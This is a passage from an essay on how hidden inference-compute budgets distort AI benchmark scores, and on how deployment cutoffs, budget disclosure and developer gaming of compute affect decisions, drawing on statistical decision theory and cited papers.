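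σ depends on which systems the reader has in mind. Across all the models of the past few years, capability varies so much that no plausible difference in budget would cause a reversal. On a shortlist of the latest models, which may differ by only a few points, a 12-point gain could easily be more than twice σ. The risk of a reversal is therefore greatest in close comparisons.

Chance variation in test scores makes a reversal less likely because it makes the two groups' scores overlap more. On a test with 100 independent questions, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 5 points from chance alone. If σ is also 5, the gap must exceed 14 points, rather than 10, for a reversal to occur. Variation in the gain does less to prevent a reversal if it affects only systems with the large budget. If their gains average 20 points with a standard deviation of 10, expected θ still falls from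 57.6 at a score of 60 to 51.1 at a score of 66.

The same reasoning applies to any hidden difference in protocol, and some raise scores by far more than 20 points, as the adapter did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A table that mixed unlabeled runs with and without the adapter would be a poor guide to which model was better.

### Reversals without a gap

A higher score can be evidence of lower capability even without two separate budgets. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, proved that for any prior belief that limits the hidden quantity to a bounded range, some distribution of errors makes a higher reading strictly worse news than a lower one. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, gives a single distribution of errors that produces this reversal for every prior belief over a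 given range.

In Heinsalu's construction, converted to points, θ is between 40 and 60 and b is between 0 and 40. The density of b falls linearly from b = 0 to b = 20, where it reaches a third of its starting height, and then stays flat up to 40. Smaller gains are always at least as likely as larger ones, and the density has no gap.

If all capabilities θ from 40 to 60 were equally likely beforehand, expected θ is 51.7 at a score of 60 and 50 at a score of 80. To score 60, a system needs a gain of 60 − θ. More capable systems need smaller gains, which are more likely, so a score of 60 is evidence of higher capability. To score 80, a system needs a gain between 20 and 40. All gains in that range are equally likely, so a score of 80 is no evidence about θ.

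The density is not log-concave at b = 20, where the falling line meets the flat part and the logarithm bends upwards. The reversal is small, though, and both theorems prove only that a suitable distribution exists. There is little data on how often real test budgets follow such a distribution, because so many budgets are unpublished.

### Why a stricter cutoff can select weaker systems

A buyer or regulator usually cares about all the systems above a cutoff, not those at one exact score. The reversal affects this group too. In the two-budget example, raising the cutoff from 55 to 66 lowers the average capability of the accepted systems.

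| Cutoff | Share of systems accepted | Average θ of accepted systems | Share of accepted systems with the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 53.3 | 18% |
| 55 | 24.3% | 54.5 | 41% |
| 60 | 11.8% | 52.3 | 83% |
| 66 | 7.9% | 52.0 | 99% |
| 75 | 1.6% | 57.6 | over 99.9% |

The systems that score at least 55 but less than 66 have an average θ of 55.7. Most of them ran at the standard budget and reached their scores through ability. Raising the cutoff to 66 removes them and leaves almost only ordinary systems that ran with a lot of compute. The average θ of the remaining systems doesn't return to 54.5 until the cutoff reaches about 71.

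Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, find the same effect and illustrate it with a journal editor. Of the papers submitted, 10% deserve a C+, 40% a B−, 40% a B+ and 10% an A−. Referees give the right grade 80% of the time. Otherwise they are two grades too high or too low, with equal probability. If the editor accepts only papers graded A or above, 5% of the papers get in, and four out of five of those are B+ papers that were graded too high. If the editor also accepts papers graded A−, 13% get in and about 69% of those deserve an A−, so the less selective journal publishes better papers on average.

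This happens because there are four B+ papers for every A− paper. Even if errors are rare, they raise more B+ papers than A− papers by the same amount.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any bounded distribution of quality, as long as quality varies at all, some unbiased error makes one cutoff almost perfect and a higher one no better than accepting everything. The error in their proof is nearly always zero and occasionally large. Raising the cutoff can therefore do the most harm on a test that is usually accurate, because the lower cutoff works so well and the highest scores come mainly from rare errors. Their later paper, *Screening Dominance* (2022), shows that adding further error that takes one of two values can sometimes improve selection by a cutoff.

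Lagziel and Lehrer show that if the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, raising the cutoff can't lower the average capability of the models that pass. Even when the property fails, raising the cutoff can lower that average only at fairly high cutoffs. By their argument, raising the cutoff in the two-budget example is safe anywhere below 50, the average capability of all the models. The average among those that pass also can't fall by more than the range of the error, which is 20 points here.

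If budgets are unrelated to capability, the systems above any cutoff are on average at least as capable as systems picked at random. This is because, for any value of b, a system clears a cutoff of t only if θ is at least t − b, and removing the bottom of a distribution never lowers its average. The average of 52.0 at a cutoff of 66 is disappointing, but it is still above 50. Whether a decision-maker should stop using a single cutoff also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

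### Rare but enormous gains

On scales without an upper limit, such as Elo ratings or time horizons, expected θ can also fall as the score rises if very large values of b are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance that extra compute adds more than t points is (10 / (10 + t))². Half of all systems then gain less than about 4 points, but a quarter gain more than 10 and one in a hundred gains more than 90. With θ distributed as before, expected θ is 53.2 at a score of 60, 52.9 at 70 and 51.3 at 100. As the score rises further, expected θ falls back towards 50.

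This is because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an enormous gain from compute than from enormous capability. If θ is normally distributed, a capability of 100 would be ten standard deviations above the mean. But about one system in 36 gains 50 or more from compute. The reader therefore attributes the whole excess to b and learns almost nothing about θ.

Suppose θ and b are independent. If the tail of b is heavier than that of any exponential distribution (apart from some irregular cases), and the tail of θ is thinner than b's by more than a linear factor, the average capability of systems above a cutoff approaches the average of all systems as the cutoff rises. If instead the tail of b is so thin that the chance of exceeding t + 1 points becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution, average θ above the cutoff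 grows without limit, provided θ itself has no upper limit.

A heavy-tailed error can also produce a lasting reversal. Heinsalu's results cover cases where capability has an upper limit and the logarithm of the error's density is convex. In the additive model, once the score is above that limit, any further increase is evidence of lower capability.

Even under the symmetry condition from *Updating Toward the Signal*, the estimate of capability can fall as the score rises. This can happen when the error is symmetric and single-peaked but has heavy tails, although the estimate still stays between the prior average and the score.

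The limit itself matters less for percentage scores, which stop at 100. Measured gains from compute level off on many benchmarks, which suggests that b usually has an upper bound too. Heavy tails are more of a concern for open-ended measures such as time horizons, which grew several times longer at AISI's larger budget.

### When capable models get more compute

So far we have assumed that budgets are unrelated to capability. Jo and Wilson warn that this kind of independence is a poor assumption for AI systems. The correlation could be positive or negative. The companies with the best models may also have the most money for testing, but small models cost less to run, so a fixed sum buys more tokens for them.

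If θ and b are jointly normal, expected θ is a straight line in the score, with slope

(Var θ + Cov(θ, b)) / Var S

The numerator is the covariance between θ and S. Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper derives the same slope in terms of the correlation. In the table, the standard deviations stay at 5 for θ and 6 for b, and only the correlation between θ and b changes.

| Correlation between θ and b | Change in expected θ per point of score | Share of the variance in θ that the score explains |
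|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.29 | 2% |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 94% |

The slope is negative only when Cov(θ, b) is less than −Var θ. This means that for each point weaker a model is, its budget must add more than one extra point on average. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a model that is 10 points weaker would need more than 4.6 times the compute, and one that is 30 points weaker would need more than 100 times. If b has a smaller variance than θ, the slope can't be negative.

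Differences that large probably don't often arise by accident. On OckBench, for instance, the small Qwen model used more tokens than the larger one but still scored far lower. But this expectation doesn't apply when developers choose a budget to make up for a weak model.

A high score is better evidence of capability when more capable models get more compute, in the sense that it leaves less uncertainty about θ. The slope is a less reliable guide to the strength of that evidence. If the standard deviation of b is 3 instead of 6, raising the correlation between θ and b from 0 to 0.5 lowers the slope from 0.74 to 0.66 but raises the share of variance explained from 74% to 86%. Each extra point of score then predicts a slightly smaller increase in θ, because part of it reflects the larger budgets that capable models get, but the estimate of θ is more accurate.

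Outside the normal case, a positive correlation doesn't prevent reversals. They still occur in the two-budget example if only systems with above-average capability ever get the large budget, and one in five of them does. A score of 69 must then come from θ = 69 at the standard budget, since a system with θ = 49 never gets the large one. A score of 71 almost certainly comes from θ = 51 and the large budget. Selection by a cutoff works better than before, but the stricter cutoff still selects the weaker group. The average θ is 56.0 among systems scoring above 55 and 54.1 among those scoring above 66.

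### What disclosing the budget fixes

If the tester publishes the inference budget and readers know how many points it adds, b, they can subtract b from the score S. In the two-budget example, a score of 60 at the standard budget means θ = 60, and a score of 66 at the large budget means θ = 46. A cutoff on S − b is a cutoff on capability, and the reversals disappear. The adjusted score still includes luck, but on a benchmark with many independent tasks the distribution of luck is close to normal and therefore log-concave, so a higher adjusted score is evidence of higher capability.

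The published compute figure has to be the amount a model actually used, because a token limit is only an upper bound for models that decide for themselves how long to work. Jo and Wilson suggest treating actual compute use as data. In their statistical model, the logarithm of that compute depends on the task, the AI model's general tendency to deliberate, and outside influences such as hardware and server load.

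Subtraction also assumes that a given budget adds the same number of points to every model. This does not always hold, since newer models gained more per tenfold increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks. Suppose the large budget multiplies every score by 1.5 instead of adding 20 points. A system with θ = 40 then gains 20 points, and one with θ = 60 gains 30. If the budget is not disclosed, a higher score can still be evidence of lower capability, as expected θ falls from 58.6 at a score of 60 to 47.1 at 66. If it is disclosed, the reader can recover θ by dividing large-budget scores by 1.5. Subtracting the average gain of 25 points would instead give 35 for the weaker system and 65 for the stronger one, an error of 5 points each.

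In that example the additive model still works on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Changing the scale may also help with percentage scores, which get harder to raise as they approach 100. On the scale that item response theory uses, going from 50% to 73% is as large a gain as going from 88% to 95%. Rescaling the scores in this way doesn't change which of two scores is better news, so the theorems apply as long as gains are additive on some scale.

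When capability curves cross, as they did for models A and B, there is no single θ to recover, so changing the scale does not help.

A ceiling on the score causes a different problem. Suppose the test in the two-budget example can't register more than 70. Every system with the large budget and a θ of at least 50 then scores exactly 70. A reader who sees a 70 and knows the budget was large can conclude only that θ is at least 50, with an average of 54.0. Milgrom showed that if the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, learning that a reading is somewhere in a higher interval is better news than learning that it is in a lower one. With the budget disclosed, a score at the ceiling is therefore better news than any score below it, but it doesn't distinguish among the systems that reached the ceiling. To distinguish among them, the tester needs harder tasks or a smaller budget.

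## When a deployment rule should rise with the score

Estimating capability is only part of deciding whether to deploy a system. A weak system may be worth using if it is cheap and its mistakes do little damage, and a strong one may be too dangerous to release. A sensible rule is to deploy if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm plus the running cost:

E[benefit | score] > E[harm | score] + running cost

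Each E[…] is an average over everything the system might be like, given its score.

In the simplest case, a system is either safe or unsafe, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets the deployment threshold by comparing the harm of wrongly deploying with the harm of wrongly delaying. If wrongly deploying is nine times as harmful as wrongly delaying, deployment makes sense only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10%.

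*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) offers a fuller calculation for companies. It adds up the labour a system saves and subtracts the costs of inference, human review and the errors that reviewers miss. (As printed, the formula subtracts review time twice.) In an invented example, a task costs $60 in labour when done by hand, or $15 when a person only reviews the AI's draft. Inference costs $5, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and each error they miss costs $1,000. The system saves $40 per task before errors and loses an average of $300 for each error it makes, so it is worth using if it makes errors on fewer than 13.3% of tasks. If inference costs $20 instead, the limit falls to 8.3%, and the score the system needs rises from 86.7% to 91.7%.

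### When one cutoff is enough

Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, showed that a decision-maker needs to consider only cutoff rules if two conditions hold. The first is the monotone likelihood ratio property. The second is that the gain from deploying (the benefit minus the harm and running cost) changes sign only once as capability rises, for example from negative below some level θ* to positive above it. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out that such a condition restricts the sign of the gain but not its size. Above θ* the gain can rise and fall, as long as it stays positive.

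If the expected gain from deploying is exactly zero at one score, it is at least zero at any higher score. Moving to the higher score multiplies the weight on each capability level by a factor that rises with capability. The weights on levels above θ*, where deploying produces a gain, are therefore multiplied by at least as large a factor as the weights on levels below it, where deploying produces a loss. Gains and losses balance at the first score, so at the higher score the gains are at least as large as the losses.

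Statisticians call the set of cutoff rules "essentially complete", which *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) defines to mean that for any rule outside the set, there is one inside it whose expected loss is no higher, whatever the truth is. *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* (Brown, Cohen and Strawderman, 1976) proves that under somewhat stronger conditions the replacement is strictly better. The theorem doesn't determine the cutoff, so a cautious regulator and an eager buyer may choose different ones, but neither needs a more complicated rule.

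*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) extends the result to decision-makers who care about more than the average outcome. It also covers gradual deployment, in which the share of users who get the system never falls as the score rises.

According to *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025), Susan Athey proved in 2002 that if either condition fails, there is a decision problem that meets the other condition but whose best decision reverses as the score rises. Not every decision is affected. In the earlier example with two hidden budgets, a buyer who breaks even at an expected θ of 45 can still use a cutoff, but one who breaks even at 52 should approve scores from 52 to 63, reject those from 63 to about 72, and approve higher ones again.

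The gain can also change sign twice, when one ability is both useful and dangerous. A system that finds software flaws may be useless when it is weak, valuable when it is fairly good, and dangerous in the wrong hands when it is very good. The best rule for unrestricted release would then approve only the middle range. Separate quality and hazard gates avoid this problem, since a system can pass one and still face restrictions under the other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use may still be worth releasing to trusted parties, if it would help defenders more than attackers.

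### Which budget the decision is about

The theorem assumes that θ is what matters, but a buyer benefits from the answers the system gives at the compute budget the buyer pays for. If staff will run the system exactly as the tester did, the buyer needs to know the score at that budget, not whether ability or compute produced it.

Buyers do need to consider the cost. In the example with two budgets, suppose the standard budget costs $1 per task. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the larger budget, which adds 20, costs about $22. Moving from a score of 60 at the standard budget to 66 at the larger one then costs $21 more per task, which is worthwhile for a buyer who values a point at $5 but not for one who values it at $2. At any given price, both buyers should prefer the higher score, so mixing budgets does no harm as long as they can see the price. If they can't, the reversal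 can return, because a score of 66 nearly always comes with the higher price.

Ali and colleagues build this kind of matching into their procedure. They approve a whole configuration, including the model, its settings, the prompts, the tools and the human review, and require a new evaluation after any change. A company that approved a system at 10 million tokens per task and later capped it at 100,000 would have to test it again.

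When the budgets differ and nobody has retested the system, someone has to carry the score over to the deployment budget. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating such an inference explicitly, listing the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. The simplest condition here is that the system gains a known number of points, g, for every tenfold increase in compute over the whole range. Then

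score at deployment budget = test score + g × log₁₀(deployment budget / test budget)

Suppose a system scores 60 with 10 million tokens and g is 8.

| Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44 |
| 1 million | 52 |
| 10 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 68 |
| 1 billion | 76 |

A company has a quality gate of 50, and its staff will use 100,000 tokens per task. The system would score 44 at that budget, so the company shouldn't rely on it. A regulator has a hazard gate of 70 and is worried about attackers who might use a billion tokens. The system would score 76 at that budget, so the regulator should restrict it. The reported 60 supports both decisions, which don't conflict because they concern users with different budgets.

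A billion tokens is only ten times what AISI allows for a single run of The Last Ones, so a well-funded attacker could plausibly use that many.

But the split depends on the slope. Eight points per tenfold increase is within the range that McFadyen and colleagues measured, but on SWE-Bench Pro the gain beyond the usual budget was only about 1 point. If the same system gained 1 point per tenfold increase over the whole range, it would score 58 at 100,000 tokens and 62 at a billion. It would pass the quality gate and stay below the hazard gate.

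### A cutoff that rises with the test budget

The same formula gives a rule for each purpose. If a system must score at least q at the deployment budget, it should pass when

test score ≥ q + g × log₁₀(test budget / deployment budget)

At each test budget this is an ordinary cutoff, and the cutoff rises by g points for every tenfold increase in the budget. The table shows the cutoffs for the two gates in the example.

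| Test budget, tokens | Approve for staff at or above | Restrict at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 38 |
| 1 million | 58 | 46 |
| 10 million | 66 | 54 |
| 100 million | 74 | 62 |
| 1 billion | 82 | 70 |

The system that scored 60 at 10 million tokens falls short of 66 and exceeds 54. Another system that scored 60 with only 1 million tokens would pass the quality gate, while one that scored 65 with 10 million would fail it. The system that passes is better at the company's budget, 52 to 49, but someone who saw only the benchmark scores would think the rule had reversed.

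The slope doesn't have to be constant. If a system only just meets the requirement at the deployment budget, its capability curve gives the right cutoff at every other budget, because more capable systems score above that curve and less capable ones score below it. Where the curve is flat, the cutoff stays the same.

The rule also holds when luck affects the scores. Once the budget is known, a higher score is still evidence of higher capability, so Karlin and Rubin's theorem applies to each budget separately. The cutoffs may need to move up or down depending on how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is, but a higher score at the same budget never counts against approval.

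If users can choose their own budgets, the buyer can compare systems by their scores net of cost. If two systems cost the same at every budget, the more capable one scores at least as high at each budget, so its best net score is also at least as high and a single cutoff on capability still works.

But the rule depends on knowing how much each system actually spent, not just its spending limit. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ran the same accounting tasks with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50, and models used an average of only 64.7% of the largest budget. The rest of the protocol must also match real use, including any feedback on answers. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where users already have a way to check answers.

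For a hazard gate, lowering the cutoff can't always make up for a small test budget. Kaur explains why a clean result may be weak evidence of safety. If a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result cuts the odds that a system is dangerous by a factor of nine. If it succeeds equally often with both, a clean result doesn't change the odds. The same is true of a test that stops long before anyone could finish the task, because dangerous and harmless systems will both fail. The cutoff of 38 at 100,000 tokens makes sense only if some of the test tasks are easy enough to separate the two groups at that budget.

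### Crossing curves

The rule fails if the curves cross. Model A from the earlier comparison scores 50 at 100,000 tokens and 60 at 10 million, while model B scores 40 and 64. If the tester uses 10 million tokens but the company's staff will use 100,000, A should pass the quality gate of 50 and B should fail it. But B has the higher test score, so any minimum test score that A meets, B also meets.

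Hazard gates have the opposite problem. At a test budget of 1 million tokens, A leads B 55 to 52, but at 1 billion tokens, A would score 70 and B would score 88. A regulator with a hazard gate of 80 should restrict only B, even though B scored lower on the test. In either case, knowing the test budget doesn't help without knowing how quickly each model improves with more tokens.

Models lose accuracy at markedly different rates when their token limit is lowered. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six reasoning models, lowering their usual limit of 256,000 tokens in steps to 1,000. The models that lost the least accuracy were generally those that used fewer tokens without a tight limit, rather than those with the highest scores. Average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. A buyer who plans to impose a tight limit can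 therefore learn from token use as well as from the score.

Raising the dollar limit in *APEX-Accounting* also helped some models much more than others. Models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, gained the most, since they could use very few tokens at the lowest limits. Raising the limit raised scores, but at any one limit models scored lower on tasks where they used more tokens, presumably because those tasks were harder. Anyone who estimated the slope g by comparing low-token and high-token tasks within a single run would therefore wrongly get a negative number.

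### When a score settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a general test for whether benchmark evidence is enough to act on. The test groups candidates that share the same evidence. If the same action is right for every candidate in a group, the evidence settles the decision for that group. If the right action differs within a group, the group is "mixed" and the decision requires measuring something else. The benchmark is complete for a decision if no group is mixed.

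A score of 60 with no stated budget fails this test for the company's quality gate. With g = 8, the group includes systems tested at 1 million tokens, which would score 52 for the company's staff, and systems tested at 10 million, which would score 44. Stating the budget separates these systems and settles both decisions. But if slopes also vary between models, for example from 5 to 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, some decisions remain open even when the budget is known.

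| Score at 10 million tokens | Quality gate, 50 at 100,000 tokens | Hazard gate, 70 at 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 46 | Reject | No restriction |
| 46 to just under 60 | Reject | Undecided |
| 60 to just under 74 | Undecided | Restrict |
| 74 or more | Approve | Restrict |

Mansouri and Arai prove that no statistic calculated from the same evidence can settle an undecided case, so rescaling the scores or ranking the systems won't help. A second test at the company's own budget would settle whether the system passes the quality gate.

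Their experiments involve chemicals, materials and small image classifiers, not language models or inference compute. In a simulation, they calibrated prediction intervals to cover 95% of the benchmark results. The intervals covered 94.98% of those results but only 10.07% of the results in deployment, which depended partly on something the benchmark didn't measure. Even when the benchmark predictions were perfect, the evidence settled only 45.4% of the decisions in the hardest setting.

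The researchers then used two public datasets. For Tox21, the evidence was seven laboratory tests on each chemical, and the decision depended on an eighth. For JARVIS, the evidence was a material's predicted formation energy, and the decision depended on its band gap, an electrical property. They compared acting on the benchmark evidence alone with a cautious policy of measuring the missing property whenever the evidence did not settle the decision.

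| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions using the benchmark evidence alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions under the cautious policy | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Candidates decided without another measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Break-even cost of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a wrong decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The cautious policy measured the missing property directly for more than 97% of candidates, so the fall in errors is less impressive than it looks. The break-even costs are more useful. For Tox21, the extra tests are worthwhile only if each costs less than about a hundredth as much as a wrong decision.

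Tox21 also shows that completeness can be too strict a standard. A single exception makes a group mixed, however large the group is. In Tox21, 97.9% of groups were mixed, yet acting on the evidence alone gave the wrong answer for only 1.19% of chemicals. But positive results on the eighth test were rare, so the low error rate doesn't mean the other seven tests were very informative. Across the whole dataset, the best use of those seven tests still produced 85% as many errors as always giving the more common answer.

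Mansouri and Arai offer a looser version, in which the evidence settles a decision if the same action is at most slightly worse than the best action for each candidate in the group. This suits a company buying a summarising tool, because the company can tolerate a few poor choices. A hazard gate may need the strict version, because one wrongly released system could do enormous damage.

In another JARVIS experiment, the researchers could add one measurement before deciding. A measurement closely related to the band gap settled 72.0% of cases, with wrong decisions on 0.54% of all candidates, while one that resembled the original benchmark settled 15.1%, with wrong decisions on 3.69%. The first measurement's success is unsurprising, since it had a correlation of 0.98 with the property in question, but evaluators face a similar choice when they pay for more testing. If the deployment budget differs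 from the test budget, they will usually learn more about the decision from one run at the deployment budget than from several more at the test budget.

### The case for a plain cutoff

A rule that adjusts for budgets and slopes gives people more to argue about. With a plain cutoff, a developer knows in advance what score will trigger a restriction, and an auditor needs only the result to check compliance. Under the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, the developer will deploy a system if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and is dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. But the policy also says that expected benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, which makes the developer's decisions harder to predict.

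*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues for a simple hazard gate in cybersecurity. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, even once. The paper uses this threshold partly because any particular success rate, such as 5%, would be harder to defend. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In the results the paper collects, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

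The proposal fixes the budget at 100 million tokens, along with the agent software and the number of runs. The budget is part of the rule because a model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so a threshold without a stated budget lets through systems that are dangerous when given more tokens. The rule is still a simple cutoff, but it keeps differences in compute from being mistaken for differences in ability. It doesn't cover attackers who use more than 100 million tokens. For them, the threshold would have to be lower, perhaps based on the number of steps completed.

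The proposal's safeguard against a single lucky run triggering the rule doesn't work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method they specify, it is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 100.

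Plain cutoffs also treat nearly identical results differently. In a trial at a bank, Ali and colleagues set two thresholds for each measure, a minimum and a higher target. Systems that scored between the two could go into use only with extra checks. The target for finding the relevant policy requirements was above 80%. Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80% and missed it, while Llama 4 scored 95% and met every target, although Gemini made half as many unsupported statements. Ali and colleagues propose collecting more data when a result is too close to a threshold to judge, and basing the decision on the cautious end of the confidence interval. This wasn't possible in the bank trial because its sample sizes weren't recorded. Setting the thresholds beforehand was still useful because it revealed that one minimum and its target were the wrong way round.

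The error from using a plain cutoff that ignores the budget depends on the benchmark. If test budgets differ by a factor of ten, the cutoff is wrong by g points for some of the systems. That error would be about 12 points on FrontierMath, enough to change many decisions, but only about one point on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens, where adjusting the cutoff would hardly be worthwhile.

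## What changes when developers choose the budget

So far, test budgets have varied for reasons unrelated to the decision rule. A developer who knows the rule can choose a budget to suit it, though raising the score is much harder than lowering it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, 5 extra points take about twice the compute and 20 extra points take about 22 times as much. To lower the score, the developer only has to set a smaller token limit, which also saves money.

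### Why a band of accepted scores fails

In the earlier example with two hidden budgets, a tenth of systems had a budget worth 20 extra points. A buyer who breaks even at θ = 55 would ideally accept scores from 55 to 62 and above 75, but reject those from 62 to 75, because a score of 65 or 70 usually comes from an ordinary system with a large budget.

The band works only if developers don't choose their compute budget to fit it. Suppose a system has θ = 45 and access to the large budget. With the full budget it scores 65, and the buyer rejects it. If its developer uses about 7 times the standard compute instead of 22 times, it scores 58 and the buyer accepts it. Any developer whose system can reach 55 can do the same, so the band accepts exactly the systems that a plain cutoff of 55 would accept.

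| Rule | Systems accepted | Average θ | Points gained over break-even, per 100 systems considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, developers don't respond | 15.7% | 56.7 | 27 |
| Band, developers respond | 24.3% | 54.5 | −12 |
| Cutoff of 75 | 1.6% | 57.6 | 4 |
| Budgets disclosed, accept θ of 55 or more | 15.9% | 57.6 | 42 |

Once developers choose their budgets in response to the buyer's rule, accepting systems that score within the band leaves the buyer worse off than accepting none. The best remaining rule is a cutoff of 75, which rejects nearly every good system that lacks the large budget. Disclosure of the budget helps this buyer far more than any rule based on the raw score alone.

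When developers can adjust their inference budgets and keep them hidden, any quality gate behaves like a monotone rule on the best score a system can attain, whatever the written rule is. A system that can reach a score of s can also produce any lower score, so its developer can pick whichever of those scores gets the best decision. A higher s only adds to the scores the developer can choose from, so it never leads to a worse decision.

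Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2024), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, apply this argument to American colleges. They consider only admission rules under which a higher test score never hurts, and point out that the college loses nothing from this restriction if students can "freely dispose" of points. That assumption fits AI systems better than students, because a developer can lower a score by changing a setting, while a student would have to get questions wrong on purpose.

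Random variation makes a score band only slightly harder to hit. Suppose it moves each run's score by about 3 points. A developer aiming for the middle of the band from 55 to 62 would land inside it 76% of the time. With two tries, the developer would land inside it at least once 94% of the time.

### Budget races

Now suppose every developer can buy up to 20 points, and approval is valuable enough that they all will if they need to.

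| Cutoff | Systems accepted | Average θ | Compute that a system with θ = 60 needs, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 99.9% | 50.0 | 1 |
| 65 | 84% | 51.4 | 2.2 |
| 70 | 50% | 54.0 | 4.6 |
| 75 | 15.9% | 57.6 | 10 |

When developers choose the budget, a cutoff of 55 accepts almost every system. Raising the cutoff to 75 restores the original standard, because only systems with θ of at least 55 can reach it. But the developers of nearly all these systems then have to pay for extra compute to demonstrate what they could have demonstrated at the standard budget.

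*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that this trade-off is general. An institution that raises its cutoff to counter gaming makes better decisions, but always makes it harder for qualified applicants to get in. The sensible cutoffs here range from 55 to 75, and the paper argues that neither end is likely to be right in practice.

The amount wasted also depends on how developers compete. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates what share of the benefit of looking capable is wasted on efforts to look capable. In the standard textbook case, it is half. When N competitors seek one prize, under some simplifying assumptions, it is (N − 1)/N, so two rivals together waste half of the prize's value and ten waste 90%. Waste falls as the number of prizes rises, so a leaderboard on which only first place matters should cause more waste than a gate that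 accepts everyone above a set score.

If costs take the assumed form, making the signal harder to produce doesn't change the share wasted, because people send smaller signals but each unit takes more to produce. So more expensive compute wouldn't make a budget race proportionally less wasteful.

In these models, the cost of a higher score eventually stops people from buying one, but a benchmark run may be too inexpensive for that to happen. With 500 tasks at $1 each, a run costs $500 at the standard budget and about $11,000 at 22 times the compute, which is trivial for a company hoping to sell the system to thousands of customers. Such a company would keep adding compute until its score barely improved. If every developer did this, scores would be comparable again, but they would measure performance at a budget that few users will pay for.

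Buyers can make a developer consider the cost of compute by approving only the configuration the developer tested, as Ali and colleagues recommend for companies. A developer that used 22 times the compute to pass would then have to use that much on every task in deployment, and either charge for it or absorb the cost. This ties the deployment budget to the test budget without anyone having to estimate a capability curve.

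### When developers differ in what they can spend

When developers compete by using more inference compute, scores rise but can still rank systems correctly by capability. A more capable system needs less compute to reach any given score. If all developers pay the same price for compute and value approval equally, the developer of the more capable system therefore has reason to aim for a score at least as high as its rivals' scores.

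The order no longer holds when some developers can spend more than others, or want to. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in their natural behaviour and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, the measure reveals more about who is good at gaming and less about natural behaviour. Showing the measure to new observers can also make it less informative for those who already used it. If a regulator adopted a benchmark that buyers rely on, buyers might therefore learn less from it.

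Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) asks what a decision-maker should do about this. Let the decision depend on the observed score x through a weight β, so that a higher β means a larger reward for each extra point. An agent then produces

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural score, γ is the agent's gaming ability and m is how easy the measure is to manipulate. In AI testing, η would be the score at the standard budget and mβγ the points that the developer buys.

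Suppose η has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the points added by inference compute have a standard deviation of 6 at full weight and are unrelated to η. The table shows the typical error in the decision-maker's estimate of η after correcting for the average number of points added.

| Weight on the score, β | Typical error, points |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 5.0 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 6.0 |
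| 0.63 (the weight that fits the data it produces) | 3.0 |
| 0.54 (the best weight) | 2.9 |

Trusting the score fully is worse than ignoring it. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the weight as developers adapt may settle at 0.63. The best weight is a little lower, at 0.54, because a smaller reward for high scores discourages developers from using extra compute to raise them, which makes the score more informative. Holding the weight there takes some discipline, because the data would then justify a weight of 0.70, and anyone looking at the results would be tempted to raise it.

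Most of the improvement here comes from recognising that developers respond, and moving from the self-consistent weight to the best one hardly matters. In slides on the same model, Frankel and Kartik (2020) show that the best weight is always at least about 79% of the self-consistent one when natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated, but that the gain can be very large in other cases.

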